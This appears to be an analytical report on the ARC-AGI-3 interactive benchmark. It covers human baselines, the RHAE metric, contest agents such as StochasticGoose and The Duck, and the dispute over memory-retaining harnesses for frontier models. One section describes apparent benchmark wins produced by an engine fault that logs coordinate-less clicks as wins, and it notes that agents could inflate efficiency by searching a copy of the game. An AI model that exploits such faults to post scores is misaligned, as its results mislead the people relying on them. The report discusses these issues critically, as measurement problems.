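To get the baselines, ARC Prize invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. The paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. Participants were paid about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They could attempt each game only once. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30, but half of the attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games without trying.

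About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted it only if at least two of them finished every level. If fewer did, the developer watched recordings to see where people got stuck and revised the game.

ARC Prize's launch announcement summed up the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." These figures measure different things. As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% follows from how ARC Prize selected the tasks. The 0.26% is an RHAE score, which also depends on efficiency. It belonged to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was not the best model at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also warned that people and machines were not scored on the same scale.

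The results for the public games, which ARC Prize made easier than the hidden ones, are a better guide to individual people. Participants finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Four games show how much this varied:

| Game | Attempts | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| ls20 | 13 | 6 |
| ft09 | 10 | 4 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |

A player can learn a game's rules without finishing it. In bp35, six of the 14 players cleared at least eight of the nine levels. They presumably understood most of the game but ran out of time or patience, or couldn't solve the last puzzle.

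These results also put an upper limit on the average human score. A person who clears five of the seven levels of ls20 can score at most 15/28, or 54%, however few actions they take. Applying the same calculation to every attempt, and assuming that nobody took more actions than the baseline, gives an average of at most about 64% across the public games. The true average must be lower, because many people did take more. The pseudonymous critic momom2 estimated the average at 40% to 80% in *momom2's shortform*, using ARC Prize's charts and help from Claude, but the top of that range is too high.

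The claim that people can solve every game is still useful as evidence that the games are fair, since people without special training worked out each one within half an hour. But a model that scored 70% would already do better than the average participant on the public games.

### The revision of April 2026

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions among testers. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the *upper median* number of actions among people who completed the level. This is the third-best result whether four or five people complete the level.

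The main reason for the change was that a lucky tester could set a baseline that good reasoning alone would not reach. On at least one level, players had to guess early on, and a wrong guess could rule out the shortest solution. The change also makes the comparison easier to understand, since an agent now has to match a typical successful tester instead of one of the best.

ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a single level from 1 to 1.15. Before this, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level could not reach 100%, however well they did on the others. Now an agent gets the maximum of 1.15 by taking about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. In a game with six levels, an agent that does this on the first five can take 26% more actions than the baseline on the last and still score 100%. ARC Prize's statement that a score of 100% means matching the baseline on every level is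 therefore no longer quite true, although the agent must still complete every level.

The revision had little effect on the launch scores. In the March version of the paper, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25% and xAI's Grok 4.20 with 0.00%. In the April version, the best score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Later models have scored far higher.

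### The squared penalty

momom2 argues that ARC Prize designed the metric to produce a dramatic gap. On this view, squaring punishes anyone below the human baseline for no good reason, the weights add to the effect, and the result is close to a yes-or-no test of whether a system matches people. The effect of squaring on a single level is certainly large:

| Agent's actions, as a multiple of the baseline | Score without squaring | Score with squaring |
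|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 80% | 64% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |

ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks a system that needs twice as many actions as a person should not get half marks, which would make a wasteful player look too similar to a good one. How much waste should count is a judgement, and other choices would be just as defensible. Without squaring, the agent in the three-level example above would get 33% instead of 25%, and it would get 50% if all levels also had equal weight.

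However, squaring can't explain why the launch scores were so low, because the models mostly failed to complete levels at all. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, since a full test can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Any level a model completes therefore scores at least (1/5)² = 4%, so a model that scored 0.50% overall completed levels carrying at most an eighth of the total weight. Without squaring, its score could have been at most five times as high, or 2.5%. These limits are somewhat looser if ARC Prize calculates the cut-off from the average person instead of the baseline, as an example in its paper suggests, but the models would still have failed to complete most levels.

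ARC Prize concedes that the cut-off may have lowered the scores a little, because a model that reaches it on one level never gets to try the later ones.

Squaring matters more for how progress looks over time. Suppose three successive models complete every level, the first with five times the baseline number of actions, the second with 2.5 times and the third with 1.25 times. Their scores would be 20%, 40% and 80% without squaring, but are 4%, 16% and 64% with it. Squaring makes this steady improvement look slow at first and then sudden, so a steep rise in RHAE does not by itself show that models have suddenly learned to do something new.

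### Free thinking

RHAE does not count reasoning, calculations or the use of tools outside the game. A model may write hundreds of pages before each move and get the same score as a person who only glances at the screen. A critic could fairly object that this isn't what most people mean by learning as efficiently as a human.

ARC Prize acknowledges that efficiency could also cover time, computing power, risk and the amount of data a player needs. It counts actions because they allow a direct comparison between people and machines, and because a player who takes fewer actions also uses less data and runs fewer risks. Its leaderboard plots the score against the cost of the run.

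Counting actions is a good way to measure how much a player learns from what it sees, because a player can't make up for missing evidence by thinking longer. In the strip game, a player can't work out whether the Step rule or the Double rule is right until the square has moved from cell 2. A system that needs few actions in an unfamiliar game must either learn a lot from each observation or have started with useful expectations, perhaps from practice on similar games.

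Once a system knows the rules of the game ls20, it can plan by writing its own copy and trying thousands of routes there, then play only the best one. A person with 20 minutes and no computer can't do this. On levels where the rules are simple but the route is hard to find, a high score may therefore reflect computing power more than skill at working out the rules.

RHAE adds the actions a player uses to find out how the game works to those it uses to win. A player that explores for 30 actions and then wins in ten gets the same score for the level as one that explores for ten and then takes 30 to win with a half-understood rule. For each game, ARC Prize also estimates the fewest actions a player who already knew the rules would need, and compares this with the best first attempts by people. The difference indicates how many actions exploration takes, but it isn't part of the score.

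## Search programs and open-source agents on ARC-AGI-3

An agent can win a game that comes without instructions by working out the rules, or by trying actions until it happens to win. In a trial contest in 2025, the leading programs for ARC-AGI-3 relied mostly on trying many actions. By December 2026, the best contest agent had scored 72.56% on hidden games, a score that an agent can't reach by trying actions blindly in the game itself.

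### The trial contest of 2025

ARC Prize ran the trial for 30 days in July and August 2025. Developers could practise on three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. ARC Prize then tested eight of the 12 entries on three hidden games. It ranked them by the number of levels completed and also calculated an early version of its efficiency score.

| Agent | Method | Levels | Actions | Actions per completed level | Efficiency score |
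|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | learns which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 14,220 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | map of screens, learned ranking of moves | 13 | 109,108 | 8,393 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | map of screens | 12 | 278,158 | 23,180 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | GPT-4.1 writing code | 5 | 11,890 | 2,378 | 8.04% |
| Tomas Engine | language model | 1 | 79 | 79 | 3.70% |

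The agents rank very differently by levels completed than by efficiency. Tomas Engine crashed often and completed one level, yet it scored slightly higher on efficiency than a program that completed 12 levels with 278,158 actions. Fluxonian came fourth among these five by levels and second by efficiency.

### Mapping a game one screen at a time

Explore It Till You Solve It is the graph-based explorer that Rudakov and colleagues built. It uses no language model and no training. It works as follows:

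1. *Label the screen.* The program splits the frame into patches of a single colour and blanks out anything that looks like a status bar, because a counter of remaining moves would make every frame look new. It then computes a *hash* of the image, a short code that is the same whenever the image is the same. Each code stands for one state of the game.
2. *List the possible actions.* In a click game, the program treats each patch as one possible click, which gives a much shorter list than the 4,096 cells. It sorts the patches into five tiers according to how much their size, shape and colour make them look like buttons.
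3. *Record what happens.* After each action, it draws an arrow on its map from the old state to the new one.
4. *Try something untested.* It picks at random among the untested actions in the current state, starting with the top tier.
5. *Head for the nearest unexplored state.* When the current state has no untested actions left in that tier, the program follows known arrows to the closest state that does. When it can't reach any such state, it moves on to the next tier.

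In the strip game from the first section, the explorer would find eight screens and test both buttons on each, which takes 16 presses plus the moves to get back to untested cells. It would certainly reach the winning cell. But even after A had moved it right from each of cells 1 to 6, it would not predict what A does on cell 7. On a strip of 100 cells it would have 200 presses to test, while a player who had worked out the Step rule could walk straight to the goal.

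Its map therefore lists everything that has happened so far but is not a world model. The list works only because, in the trial games, the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also becomes very long when several things can vary at once. If a level of ls20 has 100 positions, and the symbol has four possible shapes, four colours and four rotations, there are up to 6,400 states. The explorer has to find out what the "up" key does in each state, because it can't apply what it learned while carrying one symbol to another. Rudakov and colleagues report that it struggled from level 3 of ls20 and level 6 of ft09 onwards, where there were too many states to search.

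With 4,000 actions per game, the explorer completed 19 of the 52 levels in the six games, compared with nine for a player choosing actions at random. In full eight-hour runs, which allowed up to 96,000 actions per game, the explorer completed a median of 30 levels. It completed only 12 levels in the official test on the hidden games, compared with a median of 16 in the developers' own runs, because a bug sometimes made it keep repeating an action that reset the game. The program didn't mark such actions as tested.

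Part of the explorer's success came from clicking on patches, which are blocks of one colour, rather than from its map. A player that clicked on random patches without a map completed five levels of vc33 and two of ft09 within 4,000 actions, and the full explorer did no better on those two games. The developers had written into the program the idea that a block of one colour is an object one might click on, which is one of the core knowledge priors.

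Rudakov and colleagues also compared their explorer with Fluxonian, which completed five hidden levels with about 4,000 actions per game, while random play completed six. They take this as evidence that language models explored badly. The comparison is fair for levels completed, but Fluxonian's efficiency score was more than twice the explorer's official score, so it must have used far fewer actions relative to people than the explorer did on the levels it completed.

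### StochasticGoose and the actions that do something

The winner, StochasticGoose, came from Dries Smit of the company Tufa Labs. It trains a small neural network during play to predict whether an action will change the screen, and then favours the actions that probably will. In the notation of the first section, it estimates

P(s′ ≠ s | s, a)

and leaves open what the next state s′ will be. In vc33 it began with nearly 350 clicks that achieved nothing, and then it started to hit the parts of the screen that respond.

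This is real learning, because the network can apply what it learned from clicking one button to a similar button elsewhere, which the explorer's map can't do. But it covers only a small part of the game's dynamics. A player who knows where the buttons are in vc33 still has to find out that they move blocks between containers, and which heights the blocks should reach. In the strip game, where nearly every press moves the square, StochasticGoose would have learned almost nothing useful.

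Blind Squirrel, which placed second, kept a map of screens like the explorer's and removed actions that led in circles or did nothing. Whenever it completed a level, it labelled the screens along the way with their distance from the end and trained a network to prefer moves that bring the goal closer. The network can apply what it learned to later levels, but Blind Squirrel had to reach a goal by trial and error before it had any training data.

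None of the three leaders shows good evidence of having worked out a game's rules. They took 8,000 to 23,000 actions for each level they completed, enough to finish without knowing the rules.

### The claim that every public game is trivial

ARC Prize made the final games harder to solve by accident. According to Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, this failed completely for the 25 public games. Liew, an independent researcher, claims that simple tricks can solve all of them:

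| Trick | Games |
|---|---|
| One action, without looking at the screen | 10 |
| A click, after first observing what clicking does | 5 |
| The same action 50 to 200 times | 8 |
| The same key about 30 times | 1 |
| A varied series of up to 50 actions | 1 |

If this were right, scores on the public games would show almost nothing about learning. But Liew seems to count a game as solved as soon as the software reports a win, and one legitimate action can finish at most the first of a game's six or more levels.

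The paper's scores also show how generous this is. Liew's own agent "solved" four of 25 games and received a score of 0.2116, which is exactly 4 × 1.15² / 25, so each reported win counted as an entire game played faster than people play it. Under ARC Prize's rules, no game can score more than 1, and completing only the first of six levels earns at most 1/21.

A software fault probably explains many of the one-action wins. Liew found that in 18 of the 25 games, a click sent without coordinates causes an error in the game engine, which the surrounding software reports as a win. Liew recommends that ARC Prize fix the fault and says that the agent's runs did not exploit it. However, the agent chose from a list of action names that had no place for coordinates, and in all four ft09 runs that Liew checked, the software logged an error immediately before the win.

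Results from random play also suggest that these wins came from an error. Ten games that can be beaten by a single blind action would be hard to reconcile with the random-play checks in *ARC-AGI-3*, even allowing for easy first levels, or with Liew's own random player, which took 200 actions in each of the 25 games and won none. A click without coordinates would explain the difference, since a random player that clicks on actual cells never triggers the error.

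The random-play checks don't rule out the wins by repetition, because a random player will almost never press the same key 100 times in a row. Those wins are still implausible. Liew reports that pressing one direction key 129 times wins ls20, a game in which the player has to match a symbol's shape, colour and rotation on several maps. People needed between 350 and 1,843 actions for the eight games in this group. Repeatedly pressing one key in ls20 is likely to use up the player's energy and lives, so the software or Liew's script may have recorded a loss as a win. Liew's tables give only the action and the number of presses, which is not enough to check this.

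The paper is weak evidence that the games are easy. It has one author, and its central claim conflicts with its own baseline. It also describes a competition entry's score of 0.30 both as a public leaderboard result and as a result on all 55 private games. The paper is useful as a bug report, although Liew confirmed the fault in only one version of the software and not on the competition server. Its advice to distrust scores on the public games is also sound, but a better reason to distrust them is that ARC Prize has a program that wins all of those games by replaying human moves.

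### The 2026 contest

The full contest ran on Kaggle, where agents had to work offline, so they could not call commercial models. It offered $700,000 for a score of 100%. ARC Prize also gave smaller awards to the best open-source entries at the end of June.

Tufa Labs won again in June with an agent called The Duck. According to ARC Prize's announcement of the winners, the agent runs Qwen 3.6, an open language model with 27 billion parameters, which plays by writing Python. The model can read the game's state from Python variables. It repeatedly writes and runs code, takes an action and looks at the result. It can switch between viewing the board as an image, as a grid of characters and through a tool that picks out regions. When the conversation gets too long, the software deletes the oldest messages.

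The other two winners, Reki and forge, don't write code during play. Both show pictures of the recent frames to Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model. In Reki, the model describes what changed, gives a short plan and chooses the next one to four actions. About every ten steps, it also updates a written summary of what it has learned. Reki has a separate set of hand-written rules that favour clicks on small, rare-coloured shapes that look like buttons and stop clicks on types of object that never respond, which is roughly what StochasticGoose had to learn.

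These agents can record a game's rules in different forms. Reki and forge keep them as notes in ordinary language, such as a remark that a door opens when two colours match. A note like this can apply to a new level at once, but nothing checks it automatically against earlier frames. The Duck can write a rule as a Python function and run it, so a wrong rule can produce a visibly wrong prediction. But its software doesn't require this, and a model may use Python just to count cells or find an object.

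Elaborate software doesn't seem to have helped these models much. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made The Duck play worse, and credited its progress to images and better underlying models. The developer of forge built one component to propose several actions and another to pick among them, but the best run used neither. This is some evidence that the understanding came from the models rather than from knowledge of the games that people had written into the software. The developer of forge also found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard results poorly.

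Faisal reports that Tufa Labs came first among 4,923 teams with 72.56% in the final results, which ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026. Fields Model, the winner on ARC-AGI-2, was 1.4 points behind, and a team from NVIDIA came third with about 59%. Nobody claimed the grand prize. Tufa Labs had about four months after June to change its agent, so the description of The Duck may not match the winning version.

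Tufa Labs' winning agent must have completed levels carrying at least 72.56% of the total weight, because a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of its levels that the agent completed. It also can't have used as many actions as the 2025 leaders did, since an agent that takes 2,000 actions on a level with a human baseline of 50 scores (50/2,000)², or 0.06%, for that level. An agent that completed every level would score 72.56% if it took about 17% more actions than the baseline on each.

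An agent this efficient cannot be searching blindly in the game itself, but it could be searching in a copy of the game. Liew's competition entry tried sequences of actions before play, stored those that won and then carried them out. Trials run on the game's own code don't count as actions, so a program that can run them there can appear to learn very efficiently without learning any rule. Liew does not make clear whether the entry did this. The winning teams had to publish their code, so other researchers can check how their agents planned.

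### Searching a complete record of play

An agent that plays for hundreds of actions has to keep track of what it saw. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so The Duck drops the oldest messages and Reki summarises them. Either method can lose important information. In the strip game, an early press of A on cell 2 may seem useless to a player considering only the Step rule. Once the player also considers Double, the result of that press distinguishes the two rules. A player who has forgotten it must use another action to repeat the press.

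The contest's prize for papers went to a method that avoids this loss. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place by giving a model a complete history of its play and letting it search that history with code. He doesn't name the paper, but the lead author and method match *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* rules require a linked contest entry but not a high score, so the prize doesn't show that their agent did well on the hidden games.

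PRO-LONG logs every action in a text file, along with the action's number, the level, the attempt, the score, the agent's plan and the complete new board. It never summarises or deletes anything. The file can grow to 320,000 lines, far more than the model can read, so the model searches it with text queries or Python programs that it writes.

Fox and colleagues tested this on the 25 public games, mostly with a limit of 500 actions per game. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it, although the version without it could also write code and keep its own notes. To find out why, they gave GPT-5.5 the log but only some of the tools:

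| Tools | Score with the log |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

A model that could only read the log did no better than one with every tool but no log. Most of the gain came when the model could run programs on the log. Erasing the model's own notes and files after every turn hardly changed the result with the log (40.7%), but without the log the result fell to 19.9%.

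One of these programs shows how a record of play can become a theory of the game. On level 7 of the game s5i5, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had written its own simulator of the rules, and then did the following:

1. It took each past action from the log, together with the board before it.
2. It ran the action through the simulator to get a predicted board.
3. It compared the prediction with the board that the log recorded.
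4. Where the two differed, it revised the rule.

This resembles how a refinement loop solves a grid puzzle, with each logged move serving as an example pair. The agent chose those examples itself, and it can test any number of new rules on them without taking another action. The graph-based explorer also keeps a full record of play, but it uses the record to avoid repeating itself, whereas the PRO-LONG agent uses its own to find out which of its ideas are wrong.

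A simulator that reproduces every logged move may still be wrong about moves that are not in the log, so planning with it is a harder test. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 wrote functions that predict the next state, and added a variable when later levels introduced switches. It then searched for routes in this simulator and found some of more than 50 actions. A route that long would almost certainly have failed if the agent had misunderstood how the blocks move. The agent scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. It shows the clearest signs of a world model of any agent in this section, although it had not been told to build one.

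The log made little difference in sb26 and cd82, where the current board shows most of what a player needs to know. It helped most in games where an action's effect depends on what happened much earlier, such as g50t, in which a "ghost" repeats the path the player took before rewinding.

Other developers explicitly tell the model to write a simulator. WorldModeler does this in a prompt of about 600 lines, compared with about 30 for PRO-LONG. With GPT-5.5, it scored 45.1%, 3.9 points more than PRO-LONG, but used 5.8 times as many tokens. The gap could be due to chance, because WorldModeler played each game only once and PRO-LONG's results varied considerably between runs. Schema, which supplies a tool for testing the model's simulator against past moves, also scored within a few points of PRO-LONG. Strong models apparently write simulators without much prompting if they have access to the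 evidence.

With Claude Fable 5 and up to 2,000 actions per game, PRO-LONG averaged 94.6% and cost about $1,500. Taking the better of two runs for some games raised the average to 97.4%. These scores are for public games, and Fox and colleagues note that two of their three models were released after the benchmark, so those models may have seen the games in training. Such exposure can't fully explain the log's benefit, because Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than the benchmark, reached 42.4% with PRO-LONG, and all three models gained between 15.7 and 21 points from it.

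### Contest scores and commercial models

Tufa Labs' June agent, which ran on a model small enough for the contest's hardware, scored 72.56%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference doesn't show that a small open model learns unfamiliar rules better than Astra does.

Contest agents play the private games, while ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private ones. Any system would score lower on a set with a few more games as hard as bp35.

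The software around the models also differed. Contest teams may design theirs specifically for ARC-AGI-3, and they had months to submit new versions and watch the leaderboard. Astra's 62.7% comes from the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers it unacceptable to test commercial models with software made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. PRO-LONG raised GPT-5.5's score on the public games by 17 points, which suggests how much a team can add without changing the model.

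The budgets also differed. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on Astra's run, while contest agents could use only the computing power that Kaggle provided.

ARC Prize could compare commercial models and the winning teams' agents on the same games by running the teams' published code on the semi-private games. It can't test commercial models on the private games, because those have to stay offline. Even on the same games, a difference in score could come from the software rather than the model.

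## Frontier models on ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over memory settings

The best commercial model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize released the games in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test on the semi-private games and 99.9% in another test on the same games. The tests used different software around the model, which determined what it could remember from one move to the next. OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about how much of its own thinking a model should keep in a fair test.

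### How models failed below 1%

In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the public games. No commercial model had yet reached 1%. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote down a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the model's stated reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

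The most common failure was noticing what an action does without working out how to use it. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket of paint and dip it to reproduce a target picture. By step 4, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turns the bucket, and by step 6 it had observed another key pouring paint. It never worked out how to use the two together and scored 0%. ARC Prize calls this pattern a "false world model", but Opus was right about both keys. It had not identified the goal, so this was a failure of goal-setting at least as much as of modelling.

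The models also misidentified the games as ones from their training data. GPT-5.5 suggested that ls20, the game of symbols and doors, might be Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes its speculation that the object in the middle might be the ball. In other runs, the models named Tetris, Pong and Sokoban, and wasted actions testing rules from those games.

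Finally, a model could win a level while misunderstanding the game. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of ka59 in 37 actions, believing that a click teleports the character. The player actually has to match shapes and push them, but the first level was easy enough to win without knowing this. The win made Opus's theory look right, though it fit only the cases Opus had seen. On level 2, Opus concluded that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

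Opus tended to settle quickly on one theory, often a wrong one, while GPT-5.5 came up with many and committed to none. In ar25, a game of mirrored movements, Opus recognised the mirroring by step 4 and cleared the first level. GPT-5.5 also identified the mirroring but kept going back to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

A weakness of this comparison is that the behaviour ARC Prize describes for GPT-5.5 comes from different runs than the model's official score. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the default tests, so ARC Prize had to run it again in a mode that asks for fuller explanations.

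The Decoder expected the analysis to encourage critics who think that language models match patterns and don't form abstract rules. Models released over the next few months made that view hard to defend as a general claim. Some of the failures may also have happened because ARC Prize's software deleted the private reasoning of OpenAI's models after every move, as OpenAI later pointed out. A player who has the right idea and then forgets the reasoning behind it would behave much as GPT-5.5 did in ar25. Forgetting explains the failure in ka59 less well, because Opus kept its theory for too long in that game.

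### The climb with the Standard harness

ARC Prize's common set-up is now called the Standard harness. These are scores with that set-up on the semi-private games:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
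| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The December figures come from Faisal's account of the results that ARC Prize published that month.

The test conditions differed slightly between models. Around the time it tested Opus 4.8, ARC Prize reworded its prompt to invite models to write down context for later moves, and announced a cap on the cost of each game (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize ran OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features of Anthropic's. If it did, the interface explains part of the gap between Sol and Opus 5. These differences could not plausibly account for a rise from 0.5% to 81.2%.

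A model could score 63% by completing every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by matching the baseline on levels that make up 63% of the weight and failing the rest.

The models' mistakes changed along with their scores. GPT-5.6 Sol was the first commercial model ARC Prize saw finish a whole game. According to the analysis Alberto quotes, Sol nearly always identified the core mechanics. In the game lp85, for example, it found that parking one tile a step to the side would let another move past without disturbing it. It lost games because it could not combine what it had learned into a long enough plan.

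Scores on the static puzzles were a poor predictor of these results. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores on all three benchmarks, lists Sol at 92.5% and Opus 5 at 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, but Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

Opus 5's score came only 15 days after Sol's, which raised suspicion that Anthropic had trained Opus 5 on similar games. Guanghan Ning tested this with Witness, his own private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as two other models, and improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it can only have relied on the opening screen and prior knowledge. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

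Ning thinks this pattern fits training on one genre of game, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out broader gains in reasoning, and that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty at all. His second point is fair for the easy puzzle, but it also applies to any ARC-AGI-3 game whose mechanics are already familiar to a model from elsewhere.

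### What a model remembers between moves

A reasoning model thinks privately before it replies. The two harnesses differ mainly in what happens to this thinking after the move. According to ARC Prize's descriptions and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a move with the common set-up went like this in July 2026:

1. The harness sends the model the new board and a record of earlier moves, including any short notes that the model attached to them.
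2. The model reasons privately and replies with an action and any notes it wants to keep.
3. The harness carries out the action and adds the visible reply to the record. It discards the private reasoning.
4. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages.

The limit in step 4 leaves room for only about 42 boards, since each board has 4,096 cells and takes up at least one character per cell. OpenAI reports that boards make up the vast majority of the text. In a game that takes a person 350 actions, the model would be able to see only the most recent eighth or so of the game for most of its play.

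The Provider Adapter harness changes steps 3 and 4. It keeps the reasoning from earlier moves in a form that the model can use but ARC Prize can't read, which is why ARC Prize calls it *opaque*. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter condenses it. This *compaction* can preserve the main findings after the original messages are gone.

In the strip game from the first section, suppose a model presses A on cell 2 and the square lands on cell 3. The model reasons that this rules out the Double rule, and that pressing B next will show whether Step or Reset is right. With the adapter, it can use this reasoning on its next move. With the Standard harness, it can do so only if it wrote the conclusion down. If its note says only "A moves right", it has to work out again from the record which rules are left. Later in a long game, the record may no longer include the move it needs.

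According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness keeps the notes a model chooses to save for the whole game. A model that takes good notes can avoid much of the damage, but it has to predict which parts of its reasoning it will need later.

### OpenAI's two settings

In late July, OpenAI published an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. With the official harness, the model scored 13.3%. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI says Sol thought less before each action because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch, and that it followed more coherent strategies. With these settings, it cleared all six levels of one game in which no commercial model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

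ARC Prize had found that Sol understood the games but failed at long plans. OpenAI's result casts doubt on whether Sol is weak at planning, because a harness that deletes the plan after each step would make even a model that plans well fail in the same way. Forgetting seems to have been a large part of the problem, though the result doesn't show that it was the whole problem, since Sol still scored only 38.3%.

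OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, and the 25-point gain combines the effects of both settings. Sol's 38.3% is also not directly comparable with Opus 5's 30.16%, because Sol's score is for the public games and Opus 5's is for the harder semi-private ones. The Decoder presented the result as a claim that Sol beat Opus 5. If the settings had helped in the same proportion on the semi-private games, Sol would have scored about 22%, less than Opus 5.

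From ARC Prize's logs, OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. This is consistent with the upper limit of about 64% derived earlier from the levels that people completed, and far below the "over 90%" that Alberto gives for people. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness on harder games, so it probably already did better than the average tester would have on those games.

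### The same models with both harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks. The costs in the table are for the whole test. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports the score for the lowest setting, and ARC Prize reports the rest.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
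|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.7% |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

More thinking made the runs cheaper, because Astra finished games in fewer actions and so needed fewer calls to the model. Going from medium to maximum effort also raised the score by 24 points with the Standard harness, but barely changed it with the adapter. This fits OpenAI's account, because a model that has to reconstruct the game before each move depends heavily on how much thinking it can do per move.

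The 96.7% at the lowest setting is harder to explain. If that setting switched off private reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve. Most of the benefit would have come from keeping a better history of the game, or from reasoning that Astra wrote in its visible replies. For Astra, that would make compaction at least as important as retained reasoning.

By December, four leading models had scores with both harnesses:

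| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Faisal gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results table, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. It is presumably the adapter score, since it is much higher than the 81.2% Faisal reports for the Standard harness.

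That table can mislead because it lists GPT-5.6's 7.78% with the Standard harness in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95% with the adapter. The comparison between 99.9% and 7.8% spread widely when OpenAI launched Astra, and TNW admits that its coverage repeated it. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

### Whether a fair test may erase a model's thoughts

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July experiment by defending its common set-up, which avoids provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. If each company uses its own memory system, differences in scores may come from those systems rather than the models. A bare set-up also makes a model's weaknesses easier to see. The adapter scores are now so close to 100% that they hardly separate the leading models, while the Standard scores in the table above still differ by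 up to 31 points.

OpenAI replies that its models are trained to keep their reasoning and run that way in its products. A test that discards the reasoning therefore measures the models under conditions few customers will ever see. The human testers also remembered their earlier thinking from one key press to the next, rather than having to rely on a few notes.

Keeping good notes is useful because long tasks can outgrow any model's memory, but it is a different skill from working out the rules of a game. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. With the adapter and the same weights, it played the same games nearly perfectly, so the lower score can't mean that it was unable to learn the other 37%. The adapter score is better evidence of what a model can learn. The Standard score is better for comparing models with the same limited memory, although even there, a company that trains its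 models to write down their conclusions will have an advantage.

The adapter also gives models less special help than most of the software that contest teams built. TNW notes that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, and neither retained reasoning nor compaction contains knowledge of the games. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores side by side.

### Models that build their own harness

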